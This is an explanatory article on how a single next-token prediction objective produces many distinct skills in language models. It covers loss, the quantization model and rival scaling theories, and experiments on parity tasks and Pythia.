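# How One Training Objective Produces Many Different Learned Behaviours

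## What a training objective fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers pick a training objective, a single quantity to raise or lower, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until that quantity stops improving much. For a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the main objective is next-token prediction. Given the start of a text, the model must assign a high probability to the token (a word or a piece of a word) that comes next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where an effective model puts a high probability on "sun" and much lower ones on unrelated words.

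Networks trained this way can translate, write code, recite nursery rhymes and add numbers, but not equally well. Different parts of one network do different jobs, abilities appear at different points in training, and repeating the same training procedure can produce a different result. The objective can explain these observations only to the extent that it constrains what the network learns.

### Loss, gradient descent and the transformer

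At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

$$\ell_t = -\ln P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average of these values over a very large collection of text, and "the loss" of a model normally means this average. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a loss of 2.6088 on text held out from training for one version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities this model gave to the correct tokens was about 7%.

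The procedure that lowers the average is gradient descent. Training starts from random weights. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, works out for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a small distance the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. The update has no term for grammar or arithmetic; it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. One number, the random seed, determines all of the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

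Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads determine which earlier tokens to draw information from and carry that information to the current position. Feed-forward neurons then work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple non-linear function and adds its contribution to the list. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The heads in a layer start with the same structure and different random weights, and no designer assigns them separate roles such as handling grammar or names.

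### Why an average does not settle behaviour

Suppose that 90% of the tokens to predict come from ordinary text and 10% from arithmetic. Network A has a loss of 1.0 on ordinary text and 3.0 on arithmetic, so its average loss is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2. Network B has a loss of 1.2 on both, so its average is also 1.2. The two networks are equally good by the training objective, but they perform differently on each kind of text. On arithmetic, network A typically gives the right token a probability of 5% (a loss of 3.0) and network B gives it 30% (a loss of 1.2), so network B is about six times as likely to produce the right next token. On ordinary text, network A is a little better, with 37% against 30%.

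The objective fixes how much improvement on one kind of text makes up for a given deterioration on another. Ordinary text is nine times as common as arithmetic here, so an improvement of 0.2 on ordinary text offsets a deterioration of 1.8 on arithmetic.

Losses vary far more in real models than in this example. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Losses close to zero were by far the most common but added little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

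The objective limits this freedom because the average loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context that occurs in the data. Two networks that both reached this minimum would therefore make the same predictions on that data. No real network reaches it, and even reaching it would not constrain a network's predictions on inputs that the data never contain.

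What the objective leaves open affects how well models perform on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with equal loss after pretraining (the long first phase of next-token prediction) and found that their performance on these tasks still depended on model size, the training algorithm and how long training had continued after the loss levelled off. On three artificial datasets, larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%. Versions of OLMo-2-1B with slightly worse losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, also did noticeably better after fine-tuning (a further round of training on specific tasks) than the version with a loss of 2.6088. They differed from that version only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step.

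Other researchers have found much tighter links. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss fell on the same performance curve, and the pattern held for Pythia on six public tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) concluded that two training set-ups with similar loss on the same pretraining data will show similar losses on many other tasks, and that the choice of data matters most. These findings conflict on the effect of model size with the 2022 ones, which came from artificial data and from simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal representations. Otherwise the results seem fairly consistent. With the same data and a conventional recipe, the average loss is a good guide to many other scores, but it is a worse guide when the recipe changes or when training continues on something new.

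### Why varied text calls for varied computations

Michaud and colleagues ask what it would take to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =" with the correct answer, 9795. A network could in principle store the answer to every such sum, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a procedure for adding takes far less space than a table of that length. Continuing a conversation between two physicists takes knowledge of physics. The processes that produce text involve many kinds of computation, so a model needs many kinds too if it is to predict text well in all these places. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) traces this idea back to the 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which hypothesised that a model with enough capacity would begin to learn the tasks represented in text in order to predict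 it better.

A skill, in this sense, is a reusable computation or piece of knowledge that lowers the loss on some inputs. In the quantization model, a theory of how such skills add up to one smooth loss curve, a skill is called a "quantum". Skills can be simpler than arithmetic. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) identified groups of next tokens for which GPT-2's prediction process resembles labelling parts of speech.

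The argument shows what good prediction requires, but not whether a given network will acquire a given skill. Network A, for example, has a respectable average but can barely add. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning task on which a next-token predictor can fail even after training on many samples from that task.

### Four kinds of variety

The phrase "many different behaviours" covers several things that call for different evidence.

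Variety across inputs means that a single trained network does well on some inputs and badly on others, or uses different skills for different inputs. Testing that network is enough to find this variety.

Variety across parts means that different heads, neurons or layers matter for different inputs. Specialisation is the degree to which they do. To measure it, researchers have to examine the network's internals, usually by disabling a part and seeing which behaviour gets worse. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that separate groups of neurons handled the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum, and that the neurons for addition overlapped little with those for subtraction.

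Variety across training time means that abilities or components appear at different checkpoints of one run, gradually or abruptly. Variety across runs means that two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ in their behaviour or internal workings.

None of the four implies the others. A network could be good at French and bad at sums even though every neuron contributes a little to both. It could also use separate neurons for different tasks and end up with the same division in every training run.

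### Behaviour and mechanism

Two networks can also give the same answers using different strategies, meaning different procedures for doing the same task. Adding 2534 and 7261 requires no carrying, because each pair of digits adds to less than ten. A network that adds column by column and ignores carries will therefore answer 9795, as will one that carries correctly. If the second number is 7268 instead, the correct answer is 9802, but the network that ignores carries will answer 9792. A test must include sums that require carrying to distinguish these two strategies.

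Real models show something similar. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models write sums from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the hundreds digits add to 7 and the tens digits to 9, so a model that checks only the tens column would expect no carry and write 7 first. But the units add to 18, which raises the tens total to 10, and the right answer is 808. With only two numbers, this error can occur only when the tens digits add to exactly nine and the units carry, which happens in fewer than one in twenty cases for random digits. The strategy therefore looks like proper addition on most two-number sums, and its errors become apparent with three or four numbers. Researchers still disagree about how to describe the models' internal process. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out the dispute between a step-by-step algorithm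 and a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow pattern-matching rules.

Different levels of performance need not come from different mechanisms. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A single process biased towards common numbers would produce both figures, because 30 appears more often in text than 29.

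Ku and colleagues borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described systems at three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical realisation of that algorithm. All birds face the same aerodynamic problem in flying, but species flap and soar in different ways. A language model's training objective belongs to the level of the problem. This is the only level people know exactly, because they wrote the objective themselves, and they have to investigate the other two.

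### "Just a next-token predictor"

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is the standard citation for the view that language models only predict text. Shanahan wrote of the bare model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Whether the prompt concerns the first person on the Moon, Frodo's return to the Shire or "Twinkle twinkle", the model predicts which words are likely to come next. He has since rejected the dismissive reading of this claim. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it, and explains that his aim was to urge care with words such as "belief".

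Describing a language model as a next-token predictor is accurate as an account of its interface. The model maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and a surrounding program repeatedly samples from them. The description also has predictive power, which its critics tend to overlook. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the training objective that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. When they tested this, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. The corresponding figures for reversing a list of words were 97% and 53%.

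The effect persisted when the training objective changed. OpenAI's o1 was also trained on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was much better on rare versions of common tasks, scoring 99.9% on an unusual kind of acronym and 100% on the usual kind. But its cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. Both models are now old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones, but this is a clear case of behaviour that nobody designed and that could be predicted from the objective.

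Calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor is harder to defend. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one system trained on baseball questions and another on baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that label cannot explain why the baseball system gives poor advice on whisking eggs. A defender can fairly reply that the training data explain it, and McCoy and colleagues count the data and the architecture as part of the problem a model is trained to solve. But if the data are needed to explain the difference, the objective alone is not enough.

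Their other argument is that training after the first phase changes what a model is for, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started developing it as one. Kelsey Piper makes a similar case in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. When she asked the original GPT-2 who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence with invented history, whereas a modern assistant answers the question. A reader objected in the comments that later training only shifts the predictions and that nearly all the information comes from the first phase.

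*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, in small models, short reinforcement learning mainly made successful solutions more probable when the original model could already produce them. Longer training added a modest amount of reasoning ability. Piper's claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from later training therefore looks too strong. But Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, is right that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so its effects are not a separate layer that can be removed. Lin also points out that the surrounding system matters, citing a model with access to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

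Some writers also infer from the objective what a model cannot contain. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) argues that successful pretraining keeps only what helps to predict the next token, and that a pretrained model therefore holds no meaning. That restriction excludes less than the argument needs, because if adding numbers helps to predict the next token, the network keeps whatever it uses to add them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) shows that, given suitable data, simple next-token predictors can learn virtually any function of interest. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that lowering next-token loss can also improve text over longer stretches, to the point where tests with limited computing power cannot tell it from real text. These theorems show what is possible, but the planning failures described above show that ordinary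 training does not always achieve it.

Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, attributes the mistake to confusing what a process selects for with what the resulting mind thinks about. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. There is some direct evidence that the computation behind a token can involve later tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* reports that the model selected a rhyming word first and then built the line towards it, and that the poem changed when the researchers altered the target word.

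*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) compares calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor to calling a thermostat "just" a bimetallic strip. The description is true, but anyone who wants to know how the thermostat responds at a given temperature still has to measure it. Similarly, network A and network B are both next-token predictors with a loss of 1.2, but we can't tell from that which of them can add, whether it carries digits, which neurons it uses, when in training the ability appeared, or whether another seed would have produced it.

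## Theories of how one average loss becomes many skills

The average loss usually falls smoothly as researchers give networks more parameters (weights), more data or more training steps. The part of the loss that training can remove tends to follow a power law, called a scaling law, in which each doubling of one of these resources shrinks that part by the same proportion. But performance on many single abilities stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes or training steps and then improves abruptly, which researchers call emergence. A theory of how one loss produces many skills has to explain both patterns, and the quantization model does so by treating the smooth curve as a sum of many small jumps.

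### From skill frequencies to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues build the model on three hypotheses. The first is that a prediction problem breaks down into separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. The second is that some skills lower the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger or longer-trained network simply gets further down the same list. The third is that the frequencies with which predictions call on the skills follow a power law. If $k$ is a skill's place on the list, the fraction of predictions that use it is

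$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the data, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the fractions add up to one.

Suppose that every prediction depends on a single skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A network with the first $n$ skills still has a loss of $b$ wherever it needs a skill further down the list, so its average loss is

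$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which equals $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The first term, $a$, is loss that no further skill can remove. The second is the reducible loss, which falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. The network learns each skill abruptly, but once it has hundreds of skills, each new one lowers the average loss by too little to see.

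To get scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues need to convert resources into numbers of skills:

- **Parameters.** If every skill takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters can hold about $N/C$ skills. The reducible loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.
- **Data.** If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, and a dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ examples of skill $k$, the last skill it can learn satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and a reducible loss that falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.
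- **Steps.** If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, skill $k$ takes $k^{\alpha+1}$ times as long as the first one. After $S$ steps the network has about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, so the exponent is again $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

If $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill is needed $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, times less often than the first, so it takes about 25 times as long to learn. Having ten times as many skills cuts the reducible loss by a factor of $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5. The scaling exponent for this loss is 0.4 for parameters and about 0.29 for data and training steps. Halving the loss therefore takes 5.7 times the parameters if data are plentiful, or 11 times the data if parameters are plentiful.

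The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. For example, if lacking a rarer skill adds more to the loss each time it is needed, the curve gains only a logarithmic factor. But the result depends heavily on the third hypothesis, because the power law in the loss comes directly from the power law in the skill frequencies. The derivation does not explain why skill frequencies should follow a power law.

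### Testing the idea where the skills are known

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem they call multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which positions matter. Knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help, because odd and even are still equally likely. The researchers set the subtask frequencies with $\alpha = 0.4$, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

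The experiments used simple networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared when the number of neurons or the amount of data varied, and each subtask had a rough threshold below which the networks failed to learn it. The results for the number of neurons were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting weights affect which subtasks it learns.

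The exponents fit less well. Learning time was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of the predicted $p_k^{-1}$, so the tenth subtask took about 14 times as long as the first. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Faster learning of rare subtasks would by itself raise it only to about 0.35, so something else must contribute. The finite number of subtasks may be one cause, because a network that has learned 400 of 500 subtasks has far less loss left than the formula for an endless list predicts.

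This experiment shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce a smooth curve out of sudden gains. It can't show that language has the same structure, because Michaud and colleagues built the separate subtasks and their frequencies into the data. They also did not derive the sudden gains from the mathematics of gradient descent.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied that step for a simplified network. In their model the strength of skill $k$ is a product of two weights, $a_k b_k$, which stand for two layers. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of the other. While both are tiny they hold each other back, and as they grow they speed each other up. The strength $R_k$ after training time $T$ is

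$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

where $S$ is the strength of a fully learned skill and $\eta$ is again the step size. This is an S-shaped curve with a long flat start. As Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain, a model with only one layer has no such feedback and starts improving on every skill at once.

The formula also shows how suddenly the network learns a skill. One unit of time here is $1/(2\eta p_k S)$ steps. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength takes 6.9 units to reach half strength, and 4.4 units to go from 10% to 90%. If it starts at a millionth, it takes 13.8 units to reach half strength, but going from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4. So even in this model, the hypothesis that a network either has a skill or lacks it is an approximation, which becomes more accurate as the starting strength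 shrinks.

Nam and colleagues derived the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues for parameters, data and steps. They then fitted one constant to a network trained on a single parity skill and used it to predict when a two-layer network would acquire each of five skills with different frequencies. The predicted curves matched the results well, even though the theory had not been fitted to those results. However, the test covered only five skills, and the researchers knew all of them in advance.

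Their model has the skills built in as separate terms, so it may assume what it needs to show. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They studied a two-layer network that learns to imitate another two-layer network, whose neurons represent skills. The $k$-th of these neurons contributes to the output with a strength proportional to $k^{-\beta}$. The learning network's neurons can be drawn to several targets and interfere with one another. They proved that the network still learns the target neurons one by one, each in a short burst after a long period with almost no progress, and that the total loss follows a power law.

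But their step exponent differs from that in the quantization model. A target neuron's share of the loss falls as $k^{-2\beta}$, while its learning time grows only as $k^{\beta}$, so rare skills are learned sooner than their share of the loss would suggest. The proof also requires random Gaussian inputs and target neurons that respond to completely separate directions in them, neither of which resembles text.

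### Looking for skills in language models

In language, nobody knows the list of skills beforehand. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. The average loss of the six smallest fell as a power law of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest did not fit the curve, and they left it out of the measurement. With an exponent this small, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its loss.

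The losses on individual tokens fit the model less well. In the model's simplest form, every token's loss should be close to $a$ or $b$, depending on whether the network has the skill, so a graph of the losses should have two peaks. The measured distribution does not have two peaks, but this rules out only the simplest form, because the value of $b$ could vary from token to token. It is harder to explain why the loss on most tokens improves at several network sizes. If a prediction depends on a single skill, the loss should drop at one particular size, as it does on some tokens.

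Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens are "polygenic", a term they borrow from genetics for predictions that draw on many skills, each of which helps a little when the model learns it. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. Any gradual improvement can be described as the sum of enough small jumps, so a gradual curve no longer counts against the theory. The sharp drops are uncertain too, because the researchers had only one model of each size. Some of the drops could be random variation between runs, and the researchers say that checking this would require several seeds per size.

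The researchers also tried to identify the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each one. Two predictions that rely on the same mechanism inside the model should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many groups had a recognizable theme. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, and the numbers differed between examples, so the method was not just grouping identical tokens.

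If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall off with rank at a slope of −1.08, given the exponent of 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues count as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But on multitask sparse parity, the one case where they knew the true slope, the method was further off, giving about −1.1 instead of −1.4. A method with errors this large can't confirm the third hypothesis for language. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that skills found in this way often do not correspond to anything interpretable, and that the model treats them as independent when many presumably build on others.

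### Skills that depend on other skills

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, take up this last criticism. They ask how long a network needs to acquire a missing skill $q$, given the set $I$ of skills it already has. Only examples that require $q$ push the weights towards it. If these make up a fraction $p_q$ of the data and each contributes progress $s_q$ on average, a step of size $\eta$ moves the network a distance of about $\eta p_q s_q$ in the right direction. If the total distance is $d_q$, the learning time is

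$$T_q(I) \approx \frac{d_q(I)}{\eta\, p_q\, s_q(I)} \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q(I) = \frac{d_q(I)}{s_q(I)}$$

Minniti and colleagues call $p_q$ the demand for the skill and $\kappa_q$ its conditional complexity. The complexity is conditional because it changes as the network learns. Computing $x^8$ from scratch is hard, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times. If all skills are equally complex, the formula reduces to Michaud and colleagues' assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency.

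The extension also suggests where a power law in skill frequencies might come from. If each level of a hierarchy has twice as many skills as the level above, each 2.64 times as rare, ranking all the skills by frequency gives a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, since $2^{1.4} \approx 2.64$. Nobody has measured such a hierarchy in language, so this explanation replaces one assumption with another, though arguably a more natural one.

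Most of the evidence comes from hierarchical sparse parity, a version of the parity problem in which some subtasks build on others. Minniti and colleagues began with a flat version with 64 independent two-bit subtasks. The rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the subtasks in exact order of frequency. The average loss was also much smoother, with a transition 22.6 times broader than the median subtask's. In four further runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77, so frequency clearly matters but leaves much of the order unexplained.

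In a second experiment, each answer combined two components through the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one component can do better than chance. If that component is 0, the answer must be 1, and if it is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. The average loss is therefore half a bit, compared with about 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither component. In the subtask that Minniti and colleagues examined, the network learned one component at step 750, stayed close to half a bit for thousands of steps, and learned the other at step 12,550, which is the pattern expected of a many-skill token. The result is more convincing because the level of the plateau was derived from the theory rather than fitted to the data, although they present only a single run.

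The order in which the networks learned subtasks depended on how often each appeared in training. In a hierarchy with two levels, the correct answer for each "child" subtask combines its parent's answer with a parity of its own. The researchers changed only how often they asked about children and parents. When they asked about each child 1.1 times as often as its parent, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. The child came first in 7 of 96 cases when they asked about it twice as often as its parent, and in 73 when they asked five times as often. When questions about the child were frequent enough, the networks apparently learned its answer directly instead of building it on the parent's. If so, the skills a network ends up with depend on the mixture of training examples as well as on the tasks.

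It is less clear how much conditional complexity adds to frequency in predicting learning times. In a larger hierarchy with 60 subtasks, the frequency of direct questions accounted for 91% of the variance in log learning times. Including depth in the hierarchy as a measure of complexity raised this to 93%, and each level added about 14% to the learning time. The measured scaling exponents match the theory more closely for parameters than for data. For parameters, Minniti and colleagues measured 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32, where the theory gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34. For data, the slope depended heavily on which part of the curve they fitted. In one run, where the theory gives 0.25, the slope was 0.43 over the first half of the fitted range and 0.12 over the second half.

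They then trained a small transformer on a task with more natural structure, turning digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They used only 300 training numbers and recorded how much each update helped each prediction. From these records they extracted 13 candidate skills, each either on or off for a given prediction, and built a second model from them. It had 36% of the transformer's parameters and chose the same next word 85% of the time. Candidates that appeared later in training tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network, as the theory predicts. However, the second model named only 46% of held-out numbers without error, compared with 70% for the transformer.

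The list of skills had a practical use. The candidates included no good detector for zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 skills, and trained a model with that structure. They then trained a larger transformer to match this model's intermediate results as well as the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% overall, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with internal zeros. They have not reported what happens when the intermediate targets are shuffled, so some of the gain may come from more supervision of any kind.

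### One after another, or all at once

The step exponent in the quantization model depends on the assumption that the network learns all skills in parallel, with slower progress on the rare ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a case where this fails. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network made little progress on it until it had just about finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

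They attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent the contributions of the two tasks add up, so a task with a tenth of the gradient is learned at a tenth of the speed. Some optimisers instead use only the sign of each component of the gradient and move every weight by the same amount. While the common task dominates the gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare task makes almost no progress. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient vanishes. The rare task then determines the signs and moves the weights at full speed, however small its gradient is. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls between plain gradient descent and these sign-based optimisers.

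The Domino model idealises this process by assuming that the network learns skills strictly in sequence and that each takes the same time $t_0$. The network therefore finishes learning skill $n$ after a time proportional to $n$, whereas in the quantization model that time is proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the time to finish the tenth skill is 10 times the time to finish the first in the Domino model, and 25 times in the quantization model.

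The two papers define $\alpha$ differently, so their formulas can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues write the skill frequencies as $k^{-\alpha}$, so their $\alpha$ equals that of Michaud and colleagues plus one. Liu and colleagues also swap the labels of the two step exponents in one passage. In the notation used so far, both models predict an exponent of $\alpha$ for parameters. For steps, the Domino model again predicts $\alpha$, while the quantization model predicts a smaller exponent, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

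That difference can be checked wherever both exponents have been measured. The table gives each model's prediction for steps, calculated with $\alpha$ from the parity data or from the measured parameter exponent.

| Case | Parameter exponent, or $\alpha$ | Steps: quantization model | Steps: Domino model | Steps: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
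| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, later refit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The first two rows use measurements by Michaud and colleagues. The last two use fits that Liu and colleagues cite for Chinchilla, a series of DeepMind language models for which training longer also means seeing more data. Chinchilla's exponents are larger partly because its formula first subtracts an estimate of the irreducible loss.

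Neither model fits every row. The Domino model is closer on parity and the refitted Chinchilla data, while the quantization model is closer on the original Chinchilla fit. On Pythia, both predict a faster fall than the researchers observed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with several settings of Adam, the exponents changed with the settings, and for the best settings they tended to lie between the two predictions. The learning times reported by Michaud and colleagues also lie in between. They grew roughly as $k^{1.13}$, compared with $k^{1}$ for the Domino model and $k^{1.4}$ for the quantization model. The two models probably describe extremes, with practical training falling between them at a point that depends on the optimiser.

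The optimiser alone can therefore make two runs with the same data and loss reach a rare skill at very different times. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. In their simulations, the strict sequence held only for the first few skills and for steeply falling frequencies.

They also studied what happens when a network is too small to represent its skills separately. Each skill is then a direction in the space of weights, and the directions overlap, so progress on one skill can help or damage another. Some skills got worse during training before they got better, and some ended up worse than guessing. When skill frequencies were proportional to $1/k$, this version gave an exponent of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, whereas both simpler models predict no improvement from extra parameters. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that giving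 every skill its own block of parameters leaves out something important.

### Real units or a convenient description

Skills are real units in a strong sense if a network acquires them one at a time, each as a whole, and if the same units explain both its internal workings and its loss. In parity problems, there is a good case that whole subtasks are such units, but it is doubtful that anything smaller is. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten algorithmic problems, including binary addition and finding shortest paths in a graph. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell sharply.

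Researchers used linear probes to study networks learning addition. These probes are simple classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity, and they could detect some of the carried digits well before the loss dropped. Erasing the carry information from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from below one billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. The carry was therefore part of the solution, and the networks had begun to compute it while the loss was still flat. So a sudden drop in loss does not necessarily mean that the network learned anything suddenly. The components also did not always appear in the order that the standard algorithm would require.

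A defender of the theory can keep the idea of units by calling the carry a smaller skill and arguing that a network needs several such skills before any of them lowers the loss. For example, learning half of a NAND lowers the loss, but learning half of a parity does not, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the original model, however, a network learns skills in order of how much they reduce the loss, so a component that doesn't reduce it alone has no place in that order.

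The number-naming transformer allows a more direct test of whether skills are on-or-off units. Minniti and colleagues described the effects of training using components that had to be either on or off for each prediction and could only improve it. This description captured 45% to 53% of the variation, depending on the layer. A description with the same number of components but without these restrictions captured 75% to 79%. Part of the gap arises because updates also make some predictions worse, which the restricted version can't represent. Still, the on-or-off description misses much of the variation even in a small network doing a task with clear rules.

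There is also a way to explain the smooth curve in language models without mentioning skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $m$ between them, roughly as $m^{-\beta}$. In a dataset of $D$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about $D^{-1/2}$. A network can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as $m^{-\gamma}$ when the available context grows. Putting the two together, the reducible loss should fall as

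$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

This formula is not fitted to the scaling curve, and it closely matched the results of transformers trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The quantization model has no comparable success with language, because its $\alpha$ comes from the scaling curve it is meant to explain. However, the formula still depends partly on training results, since Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which they expect to fail for shallow networks. They cover only the case where the amount of data limits performance.

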